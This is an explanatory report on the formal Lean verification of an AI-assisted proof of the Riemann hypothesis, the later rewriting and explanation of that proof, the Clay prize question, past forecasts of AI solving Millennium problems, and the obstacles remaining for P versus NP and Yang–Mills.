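Eight days before Alpöge's release, the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, published four criteria for judging any claim that Lean has checked a proof. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the new proof met all four.

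The code first has to compile, which means that Lean can read every file and build the complete proof. This took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof export, a file that contains only the finished proof, so no files are missing and the proof doesn't work only on Alpöge's computer. However, Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, and such a program could tamper with the result. Volunteers therefore repeated the process on a system cut off from the network and ran the later checks on the export, which cannot run anything.

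The next check listed the axioms behind the theorems, which were only Lean's three standard ones. Mathematicians use these routinely. Roughly, they state that two statements that imply each other are equal, that equivalent objects can be treated as a single object, and that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection. If Alpöge's code had assumed the Riemann hypothesis, or skipped a step with "sorry", an extra axiom would have appeared on the list.

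A proof can pass both checks and still prove the wrong statement. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it. It has the usual form, except that it also has to exclude s = 1, where the zeta function is infinite but Lean still assigns it a value.

Volunteers wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly this statement. The Mathlib files in his archive were also identical to the official ones, so nobody had redefined the zeta function. People still had to read Mathlib's definitions to check that they match the usual mathematical ones.

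Another result avoids even that step. Its statement does not involve the zeta function, so an error in Lean's definition of that function would not change what it means. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of n's divisors is less than about 1.781 × n × log log n. When n is 10,080, the sum is 39,312 and the limit is about 39,877. Volunteers derived Robin's inequality by combining Alpöge's proof with an existing Lean formalization, and Maier reports that the combined proof passed a full check.

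Finally, the kernel that checks the proof might contain a bug, like the one that let Lean accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Several people have written independent kernels in different programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, as Hindustan Times explains. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran a number of them on the proof. The kernel nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. In a third, lean4lean, five files reached a limit on calculation steps and passed once he raised it. Two kernels, con-leche and con-ron, also come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

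The community's statement of "full confidence" came before all the tests had finished. On the morning of 22 November, Lean's official comparison tool, Comparator, was still running its kernels on the main proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formal mathematics, was waiting for the result. But several complete checks had passed by then, and none had failed.

No checker can explain the proof. Buzzard told the Hindustan Times that mathematicians were in the "ridiculous" position of knowing that the proof is correct without knowing what it is.

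### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers immediately tried to shorten the code. A project called rh-trim found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it, and that the rest builds the necessary tools, many of them established theories that Mathlib did not yet contain. Deleting unused material removed at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version they rewrote with Claude. It proves the same five theorems and comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The compact edition has roughly one line for every 230 in the original. An ordinary 12-core computer can compile it in one to two hours if Mathlib is already installed.

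Sernau did not describe his method in full. ITHome quotes him as saying that he replaced defined terms with their definitions until he had one long, flat proof. He then looked for simplifications and packed the result back into definitions. This let him remove redundant steps that were far apart in the original files. Some parts needed new arguments, including one that had involved Vandiver's conjecture, an open question in number theory. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while Sernau and his colleagues gave directions.

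Besides Anthropic, a commenter also tried this and claimed to be about 70% of the way through a shorter proof, written with an OpenAI model on a $100 subscription. Nobody seems to have checked his claim.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports his own checks of both versions at the University of Waterloo. In a five-hour run on 26 November, Comparator confirmed that the compact edition proves exactly the five required statements, and all six of Comparator's kernels accepted the proof. Comparator could not isolate the code from the rest of the system on his computers, but Sutherland's isolated runs gave the same result.

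These checks made the unfinished tests of the original much less important. The short proof establishes the same theorems, so the Riemann hypothesis would still be proved even if someone found a fault in the original's 17 million lines.

The rewriting also showed that the original's length was a poor measure of its difficulty. In a footnote that misled people even more, Alpöge had written that his attempt at a written version reached more than 250,000 pages, and many newspapers repeated this. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 23 November he said it had been a joke. He found large numbers funny and had not expected anyone to take this one literally. He also admitted that the code was "full of garbage", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

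### Attempts to explain the proof

The 76,000 lines of Lean do not explain the argument to a mathematician, so Rubinstein began a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The first version, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265.

The guide covers only the zeta function. Rubinstein derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates and one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. He proves the estimates from published theorems, but he reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses and proves none of them outright. The Lean code does prove the main inequality, so the gaps are only in the explanation, but a reader relying on the guide alone must take the thirteen hypotheses on trust.

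Rubinstein also works through the simplest case in full. It involves the lemniscate, a figure-eight curve closely related to the equation y² = x³ − x. That equation has an unusual symmetry, called complex multiplication. If x and y satisfy it, so do −x and iy, where i is the square root of −1. In a later 15-step outline of the proof, Rubinstein connects the distribution of primes with curves that have this kind of symmetry and with theta functions.

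By 1 December, a project called rh-lean-roadmap had published a longer account of 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki had prepared another of 1,155. Both let readers follow the argument step by step and compare it with the Lean code. AI did much of the writing, and according to Root.cz no independent person had reviewed either account in full. In December, no journal had yet published a complete account.

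It is therefore too early to know how much of the mathematics is new. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford, says new concepts can't yet be separated from existing techniques. Keating thinks the proof uses "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof, which relied on many familiar ideas, but those ingredients may not be new. Rubinstein's guide lists the published results that the Lean code uses, and much of the original code formalizes existing theories.

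Others have already tried to extend the method. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced a proof for the Dedekind zeta functions of two large classes of number systems. A Dedekind zeta function does for a larger number system what the ordinary zeta function does for the whole numbers. For the numbers a + bi, it is the ordinary zeta function multiplied by the L-function at the start of this section, so Alpöge's theorems already covered it. For many other systems, it is not a product of functions those theorems cover.

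An independent check the next day confirmed that Axiom Math's code compiles. But the proof takes three theorems from the literature as extra axioms. Until somebody confirms that the code states those theorems correctly, the result is less certain than Alpöge's.

### A draft written without AI

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, a second attempt at the problem appeared online. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for almost 12 years, since the first year of his doctorate at Stanford. His 940-page draft, *The Music of the Primes*, takes a completely different approach and concerns Hecke L-functions, a family that includes the Dirichlet L-functions. A complete proof would therefore establish more than Alpöge's does.

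Masullo did not use AI, partly because he feared that a model might reproduce his ideas without credit. He had planned to spend another year on the text with Brian Conrad, his former supervisor at Stanford. Conrad told the Washington Post that Alpöge's announcement forced them to choose between publishing early and letting people conclude that creative work now requires AI. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, then posted the draft on his blog and asked other mathematicians to examine it.

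About eight hours later Vakil added that several people had reported problems, found with the help of AI models. He did not give details or judge whether the overall strategy works. Conrad had described the draft as credible and without major gaps, but on page 522 Masullo left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros are, which the whole argument needs. Masullo says the paper is not fit for submission. For now it is a research programme that may lead to a proof, and the newspapers that called it a rival proof overstated its status.

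### Conrad's objection

Conrad also criticized Alpöge, calling it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof he did not fully understand. Authors normally have to be able to answer questions about their proof so that readers do not have to reconstruct it. Alpöge did not dispute the facts. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

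His main reasons were that he did not want to attach a poor machine-written paper to such an important problem and could not yet produce a readable one. He still intends to learn the argument and write it up properly. He also wrote that he could not bear to wait any longer. He had messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as soon as the proof came together on 15 November, but the company was about to sell shares to the public and there was "a constraint to respect".

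Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied any financial motive. Freedom Bunker notes that Anthropic's shares were falling towards their offer price of $83 on the morning he published. Announcing the proof before the sale would have done more to raise the offer price, though the company could still benefit afterwards.

Conrad's objection is reasonable, even though he had a personal stake because the release had just upset his former student's plans. More than a hundred volunteers worked on code that Alpöge admits he should have cleaned up, and his colleagues produced a far shorter version within five days. If he had waited for that version, he would have spared other people much of the work. Waiting until he understood everything would have been harder to justify, since it could have taken months or years, and Masullo and others would have kept working on the problem without knowing that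 somebody had solved it.

### Who gets the million dollars?

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era". He added that "the conversations are ongoing", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

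According to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, the institute will consider an award once formal verification is complete. By the end of November, Lean users had already done most of what "formal verification" usually means, so Bridson may have meant the institute's own review.

The existing rules are also an obstacle. The two-year wait that applies to the Navier–Stokes proof applies here too, and International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that it starts only with publication in a qualifying outlet. No journal had published a complete account by December 2026, so an award is unlikely before the end of 2028. By then the institute will have to decide how much credit belongs to Alpöge, and without his prompts it has only his own account as evidence.

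## How forecasts of famous problems being solved turned out

Most forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to stay open for decades. In November 2025, the median date for a solution on Metaculus, a website where people give probabilities and dates for future events, was December 2059, though only 21 people had answered. The figure appears beside a broader question by the user isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* The results of 2026 seem to have led forecasters to expect a solution sooner. After Alpöge's announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, wrote that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". If he meant a comparable group, the expected date had moved about 24 years earlier in a single year and was still nine years too late.

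### What counts as solved

Nobody can score a forecast unless it specifies what has to happen and by when. The essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (August 2026) sets out an "AI Capability Conjecture" that deliberately leaves both open: in the near future some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, perform some research-level tasks at some success rate. Someone who expects help with routine lemmas and someone who expects a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can both agree with that.

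Many real predictions are just as open-ended. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, quote an earlier writer who thought "the time will come" when the Riemann hypothesis would be "fair game for automated reasoning programs". He was right, but he gave no date, so nothing could have proved him wrong. Dean and Naibo's own sceptical argument has the same problem. They hold that results in logic and complexity theory make finding proofs inherently difficult, and that the successes of language models do not count against this. Those results are about proof search in general, so solving any single conjecture would not contradict them.

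Whether a dated forecast came true can depend on whether "solved" means proved or officially recognized, because the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes a solution only after it has been in print for two years. On 4 December 2026, the Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* called Alpöge's announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" but did not declare the problem solved. It said that understanding the proof would be arduous and that evaluating it without hurry was still valuable. AI has therefore helped to solve at least one Millennium problem, but the Institute has not officially recognized any solution involving AI. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* cites the BBC as reporting that researchers have less confidence in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof than in the Riemann proof.

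### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers. They asked some of them when AI would, without help, routinely come up with and prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this happening within about 43 years, or by around 2059.

That milestone is closer than the researchers expected, but AI may not have reached it yet. Gowers would have recommended the unit distance disproof to one of the best journals, but one such paper doesn't show that AI can produce them routinely, and people had posed the problem. According to *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), papers in which AI had done substantial work covered 717 named open problems by August 2026. Of these, 103 were still open and 93 were partly resolved, which leaves at most 521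 full solutions. They include a disproof for the Lindenstrauss retraction problem, which dates from 1964, but also answers to questions people had only just asked.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the median forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to "prove math theorems" within 21.8 years. Only two people answered that question, one with 3.5 years and the other with 40, so the median is only the midpoint between two very different forecasts.

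### Odds on the Millennium problems

The largest expert forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In 2025 its members estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Help counts as substantial if five specialists would agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without the AI.

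The panel has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. Their median forecast was 10% for 2027 and 20.4% for 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports a median of 60% for 2040. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts about world events. Their median for 2030 was almost the same as the experts', at 20.5%.

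Dan Mayland, one of the superforecasters, explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He noticed that the Clay Institute's rules require a two-year wait after publication, so a solution would have had to be in print by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. He therefore gave only a 2% chance by the end of 2027, but 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

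Whether 2% was a good forecast depends on which outcome counts. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the official answer for 2027 is no, as now seems almost certain, Mayland's careful reading of the rules will give him a score of 0.0004, compared with 0.01 for the median expert. If the proof itself counts, he scores 0.96 and the median expert 0.81.

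Understanding AI reports that the institute's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. This may be the LEAP forecast for "by 2027" with the deadline read differently. If it is a separate forecast, it was also too low, though an event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

Forecasts from open websites vary much more, partly because the questions have different terms. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* includes solutions by people. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked only about AI and set a deadline of July 2025. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has the strictest terms, requiring the AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed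 journal.

Traders on Manifold bet play money on whether AI will solve famous problems. *Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?* accepts any problem from three published lists, including the Clay Institute's. *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* is a yes-or-no bet, while *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* offers several ranges of years for the same event. *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* closes a year before the deadline in its title, the end of 2028. A commenter on that market asked whether a mathematician with computer help would count, which is now the main difficulty in scoring these forecasts.

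The outcomes in the table show whether the mathematical problem was solved, regardless of official recognition, and they count a proof found jointly by a person and an AI.

| Site or author | Event | Date of the figure | People | Forecast | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clearthis and Caracoa | AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | November 2024 | 73 | 1% | Did not happen |
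| Metaculus | Anyone solves one before 2028 | January 2025 | 182 | 58% | Happened |
| Manifold | AI solves one by the end of 2027 | April 2025 | 86 | 24% | Happened |
| Manifold | AI solves one before 2030 | July 2025 | 173 | 31% | Happened |
| Manifold | AI solves one in 2025–2029 | July 2025 | 46 | 55% | Happened |
| Manifold | AI solves a problem from any of three lists before 2030 | July 2025 | 275 | 71% | Happened |
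| Metaculus | AI solves one independently and a journal publishes it | August 2025 | 18 | Median August 2035 | No journal publication yet |
| isinlor | AI solves the next one | November 2025 | 230 | 38% | Happened |

Traders on the American exchange Kalshi bet real money on when the institute will next award a prize. In late February 2026, their prices implied a 16% chance of an award before 2028, 33% before 2030 and 57% before 2035 (Octagon AI, 2026). These low odds are poor evidence that traders doubted a solution was near, because the two-year rule delays any award. The 16% was in fact too high, since an award before 2028 was possible only if a correct solution was already in print.

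### Tao, Hassabis and Anthropic

In December 2025, Terence Tao predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI would go through the literature and try thousands of conjectures. He expected thousands of solutions, a few of them "quite high-profile". Ten months later, OpenAI published results from a run on about 4,000 problems. The run produced far fewer solutions than the thousands Tao expected, but he was right that AI would find them by trying problems in bulk, and the high-profile ones came sooner than he suggested.

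He was much further off about the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI reports that he had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. This was a passing guess, made without a probability, and it fits his view from March that the problem would need new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A section of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, also from March, is headed "Human-AI hybrids will dominate math for a lot longer". Alpöge's work with Claude is one such hybrid, but OpenAI's model had solved the unit distance problem without a human partner.

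Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came closest on the date. In January 2025 he said that his company might be a year to a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, which put the solution between January and July 2026. Later press reports suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes. OpenAI announced its proof on 8 September.

This forecast was about two months too early for AI in general, and for his own company it was wrong, or at least has not come true yet. In June 2025, the Spanish newspaper El País reported on Google DeepMind's work with the mathematician Javier Gómez Serrano. Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* cites that report as calling a solution "imminent", but by March 2026 traders gave the team a 13% chance of meeting the deadline.

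Outsiders couldn't easily tell whether Hassabis knew something or was advertising. Mayland writes that his judgement on this influenced his forecast more than anything else, and his probability for 2030 was twice the panel's.

People at AI companies did not always forecast well either. Claude's failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026 raised the share of zeros known to be on the critical line from about 42% to 67.2%, according to Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*. Anthropic saw no way to get from that result to a proof. It may well have been right about those techniques, because Alpöge's timeline begins two months later with a different method.

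### Why most forecasts were too late

On Metaculus, the median date for an AI to solve a Millennium problem independently moved later during 2025. In January it was December 2033, and the 14 forecasters gave a 39.3% chance of a solution before 2030. By August, a month after AI systems reached gold at the Olympiad, the median was August 2035 and the chance before 2030 had fallen to 26.8%. If forecasters thought famous conjectures were far off because models could not count Alice's sisters, their dates should have moved earlier as models stopped making such mistakes.

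Only 18 people were forecasting by then, so a few newcomers could have caused that change. But the forecasting contest on the MATH benchmark supports the same conclusion. In 2021, forecasters expected the best score to rise from 6.9% to about 50% in four years, so the models' current errors did not stop them from predicting rapid progress. Elementary errors probably explain some sceptics' views better than they explain the median forecasts.

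There is stronger evidence that forecasters treated problems that are hard for people as equally hard for machines. A commenter on Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* estimated the chance from the past rate of solutions. The problems had been open for a combined 500 years and people had solved one, so the commenter gave each a 1 in 500 chance of being solved in any year. For six problems over seven years, that gives about 8%, which the commenter rounded up to 9%. Another commenter thought only an extreme AI doomer or somebody "insane" would bet on a solution.

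The calculation is reasonable if whoever works on the problems stays about as capable as before. At that rate, the chance of two solutions in the same year is roughly 1 in 17,000, so if both 2026 proofs are correct, the assumption of constant ability was almost certainly wrong. Mayland made a similar estimate, of one solution for seven problems that were each about a century old. But he also warned himself that problems he found extremely hard might be fairly easy for a machine, and his forecast for 2030 was higher than the panel's.

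Some people went further and treated a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of machines that could do anything. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into a computer to prove the hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT joked in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet". He added that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of anyone's problems. In November 2026, Sutherland was running proof checkers on the result.

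Anyone who thinks this way will expect the proof only when they expect AI to surpass people at nearly everything, but AI solved these problems while it was still uneven at other work. Forecasters do seem to link progress in mathematics to AI progress in general. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on FrontierMath. Mayland based his 80% for 2040 partly on the chance of very powerful AI by then.

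AI still solved problems roughly in order of their difficulty for humans. It reached Olympiad gold first, then solved minor open problems, and then famous ones. Forecasters were wrong to expect long gaps between these stages. Only 16 months separated the gold medals from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

It is harder to test whether forecasters overlooked proof checkers. They clearly expected AI to get good at formalization, which means turning a proof into a form that a computer can verify. In December 2024, 127 people on Metaculus gave a median probability of 85% that AI would be able to do this for any proof in the literature before 2030 (*Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs*). A few weeks later, the median forecast for the solution of a Millennium problem was still years after 2030.

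These views would be consistent if a checker only confirmed proofs that somebody had already found, but it also makes proofs easier to search for and provides rewards for training. Forecasters may have overlooked these effects, though nobody seems to have asked them. Lean's role in the 2026 results was mixed. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof before Astra translated it into Lean, so Lean confirmed the proof but may have contributed little to finding it.

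The two-year rule partly explains the low odds for 2027 and 2030, as Mayland suspected when he saw the panel's medians, but it cannot explain a median of 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis.

### Choosing forecasts after the fact

In July 2025, traders on one Manifold page gave AI a 31% chance of solving a Millennium problem before 2030, while traders on a nearly identical page gave it 55%. With this many forecasts, it is easy to make forecasters look foolish by quoting the 21 people who said 2059, or wise by quoting the 182 who gave a 58% chance of a solution before 2028. Metaculus users were right that AI would not solve a Millennium problem before July 2025. In December 2024, they gave a 92% chance in Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, which is conditional on somebody proving or disproving it by 2100.

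The misses in the table are closer to one large error than to several separate ones. Nearly all of them depended on how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, so anyone who underestimated that would have been wrong on all of those questions.

Forecasts that were too early are easier to forget. Simon's ten-year forecast missed by more than half a century, and the 2019 respondent who gave even odds within 3.5 years was probably too early, unless small new theorems counted. If Hassabis's company had been working on a harder problem, few people would remember what he said in January 2025. He deserves credit for giving a date in advance, but one success is weak evidence that his next forecast will be as good.

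People's memories of what they expected are even less reliable. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Kit Yates wrote in the Live Science article *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* that AI had reached a level many of his colleagues had not expected to see for years or decades. His claim is plausible and agrees with Tao's guess, but it does not show how many mathematicians expected such a long wait or what odds they would have given.

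### Forecasts for the four remaining problems

If both 2026 proofs stand, four Millennium problems are left:

- P versus NP is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.
- The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture is about how many solutions in fractions an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1 has.
- The Hodge conjecture is about which features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind.
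- The Yang–Mills problem is to put the theory behind nuclear forces on a rigorous footing and show that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists the Hodge and Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjectures among the problems on which AI had claimed progress by October. However, the Clay Institute's December update discusses claimed solutions only for Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis.

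In September 2026, when five problems were left, the mathematician Andrei Sobolevsky of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology predicted on RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, that most or all of them would be solved within five to ten years. He admitted that he could easily be wrong, either because he was too optimistic or because AI might solve them all by New Year. The Riemann hypothesis was solved about two months later.

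The Estonian technology commentator Kristjan Port wrote in December, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, that some and perhaps all of the open problems might be solved within a couple of years, probably by AI. According to Globes, Martin Bridson of the Clay Institute expects scientific breakthroughs that researchers thought were decades away to arrive much sooner.

None of the three gave a probability, and all spoke just after a dramatic success, when people are tempted to assume that the next one will follow as quickly. The older numerical forecasts are no better. In November 2025 the median Metaculus forecast for a solution was May 2052 for Yang–Mills and September 2072 for P versus NP, but the same small group's forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was 33 years too late.

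Around 2023, Manifold traders gave a 70% chance that at least two of the seven Millennium Problems would be solved by 2040 and a 50% chance that at least four would be, according to an exchange on the market *Will at least 4 of the 7 Millennium Problems be solved*. Since the Poincaré conjecture had already been solved, these odds imply that if one more problem was solved by 2040, there was a 71% chance that at least two others would be too. One reason to expect this is that an AI able to solve one problem might solve several. The opposing argument is that the easiest problems get solved first, leaving the harder ones.

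Two of the people there also bet money. One agreed to pay $1,000 if fewer than four of the problems are solved by 2040, and the other agreed to pay $2,000 if at least four are. At those odds, betting on at least four makes sense for anyone who thinks the chance is above one in three. The Poincaré conjecture and the two proofs of 2026 would make three, so one more solution in the next 13 years would win the bet for the person who bet on at least four.

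## Where progress could still stall

AI reached a major open result with the Riemann proof, but its progress could still stall. The four remaining Millennium problems may be hard in ways that the Riemann hypothesis was not. P versus NP is the clearest case, because researchers have proved that many existing methods cannot settle it.

### P versus NP and its three barriers

The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a program can answer within a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n³. NP contains the questions for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. In 3-SAT, the standard example, the input is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, each of the form "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the question is whether some choice of values meets all of them. Checking one choice takes a single pass through the list,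 but 100 variables allow about 10³⁰ choices. A fast program for 3-SAT would lead to a fast program for every other question in NP. Most experts think no such program exists, but proving this requires ruling out every program that anyone could ever write.

Some proofs use only a program's output and ignore how the program works. They construct a second program that runs the first and does the opposite of whatever it outputs, as Turing did to show that no program can always predict whether another will stop. Such arguments still work if every program can also consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers one type of question in a single step. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that makes P and NP different and another that makes them equal, so these arguments alone cannot settle whether P equals NP.

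The oracle that makes P and NP different can be a hidden table with 2^n entries, where the question is whether any entry is 1. Checking a proposed position takes one look-up, but finding one can take 2^n. The oracle that makes them equal is powerful enough to do all the searching itself, so being able to check solutions gives no advantage. An argument that works with every oracle therefore can't prove that P and NP differ, because it would also prove that they differ with the second oracle, where they are equal. This barrier is called relativization.

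Another approach uses circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates. If 3-SAT needs circuits that grow faster than any power of the input's length, then P and NP differ. The obvious plan is to find a property that no function with small circuits has, and show that 3-SAT has it. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained why this plan tends to fail. They called such a proof natural if most functions have the property and a program can quickly test for it in a table of a function's values. The test would then distinguish random functions from functions with small circuits. But cryptographers believe that some functions with small circuits look random to every fast test. If they are right, no such property exists.

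By 1990 researchers had got past relativization by turning logic into algebra. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x. Substituting other numbers, such as 5, can then reveal properties of a formula that an oracle would hide. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this technique is still not enough to settle whether P equals NP. They extended the oracles to other numbers in the same way and found that P and NP could still be equal or different, depending on the oracle. They named this barrier algebrization.

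All three barriers to resolving P versus NP apply to proof methods, whether a person or an AI uses them. A model that recombines those methods from the existing literature will fail however much computing power it has, so P versus NP is the best candidate for a problem where AI progress could stall.

But the barriers do not cover every method. In 2010 Ryan Williams, now at MIT, avoided the known barriers when he proved that small circuits of one restricted kind cannot solve some very hard problems. His proof started from an algorithm slightly faster than trying every possibility.

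AI has since found a much faster algorithm than experts thought possible. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which hundreds of papers assume, is that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had refuted it. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, gives the new running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). For a million variables, ignoring constants, the number of steps has about 117,000 digits, compared with about 301,000 for trying every combination of values and 19 for a polynomial running time such as n³. The algorithm is therefore far too slow to put 3-SAT in P, and it is also too slow to break the codes behind the natural-proofs barrier.

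The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, agreed to examine the work with Williams. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* adds that the three asked people not to treat their participation as certification.

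If the refutation holds, experts were wrong in at least one important case about what is computationally hard. In the blog post *Another AI Breakthrough*, which is largely an explanation by Claude, Twyman reports that Williams now wants computer scientists to give more weight to the possibility that P equals NP. If P does equal NP, the solution might be an algorithm, and AI has already found several constructions that people had assumed did not exist.

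If P and NP differ, proving lower bounds on circuit size would be an earlier test of AI than proving the full result. Before 2026, the best lower bound for general circuits solving an explicit problem in NP was only slightly more than 3n gates, where n is the input length. An AI proof that some such problem needs more than any fixed multiple of n gates would be strong evidence that models can get around the barriers. If several generations of models kept finding better algorithms but never proved a bound like this, that would suggest a real limit to their progress.

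### Yang–Mills: constructing the theory first

In the Yang–Mills problem, mathematicians first have to construct the object they want to study, whereas they had a precise definition of the zeta function long before they could locate its zeros. Yang–Mills theories are quantum field theories, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles. Chatterjee remarks in *Yang–Mills for mathematicians* that physicists make surprisingly accurate predictions with such theories "without really understanding what these objects are".

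Physicists calculate by averaging over every possible arrangement of a field in space and time. These arrangements form a space with infinitely many dimensions, and nobody has a general definition of an average over it. Mathematicians therefore start with a grid of points in a box, where the average is an ordinary but very large integral. They shrink the spacing towards zero and let the box grow without limit. Some quantities become infinite as the spacing shrinks, so mathematicians have to prove that these cancel and that what remains obeys quantum mechanics and special relativity.

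*Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official description of the problem by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, asks for this construction and for a proof of a mass gap, meaning that the lightest particle has a mass above zero. With a mass gap, the influence of one point on another falls by a constant factor for each extra unit of distance, whereas it can fade much more slowly without one.

OpenAI announced the construction on the same day as its new algorithm. It asked five physicists, including Jaffe, to review the work, and they said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean correspond to the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet published. Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman also say they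 have a construction, but it is tens of thousands of pages long and unchecked, according to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a Columbia University blog.

That post also raises the question of how anyone could show that the theory exists in infinite space without learning enough about it to know whether it has a mass gap. One possible explanation is a common kind of existence proof, which shows that at least one limit exists without showing that it is the only one. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … has no limit, but taking every other term gives a sequence whose limit is 1 or −1, depending on the starting term. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, OpenAI's paper leaves open both the uniqueness of the infinite-volume limit and the mass gap.

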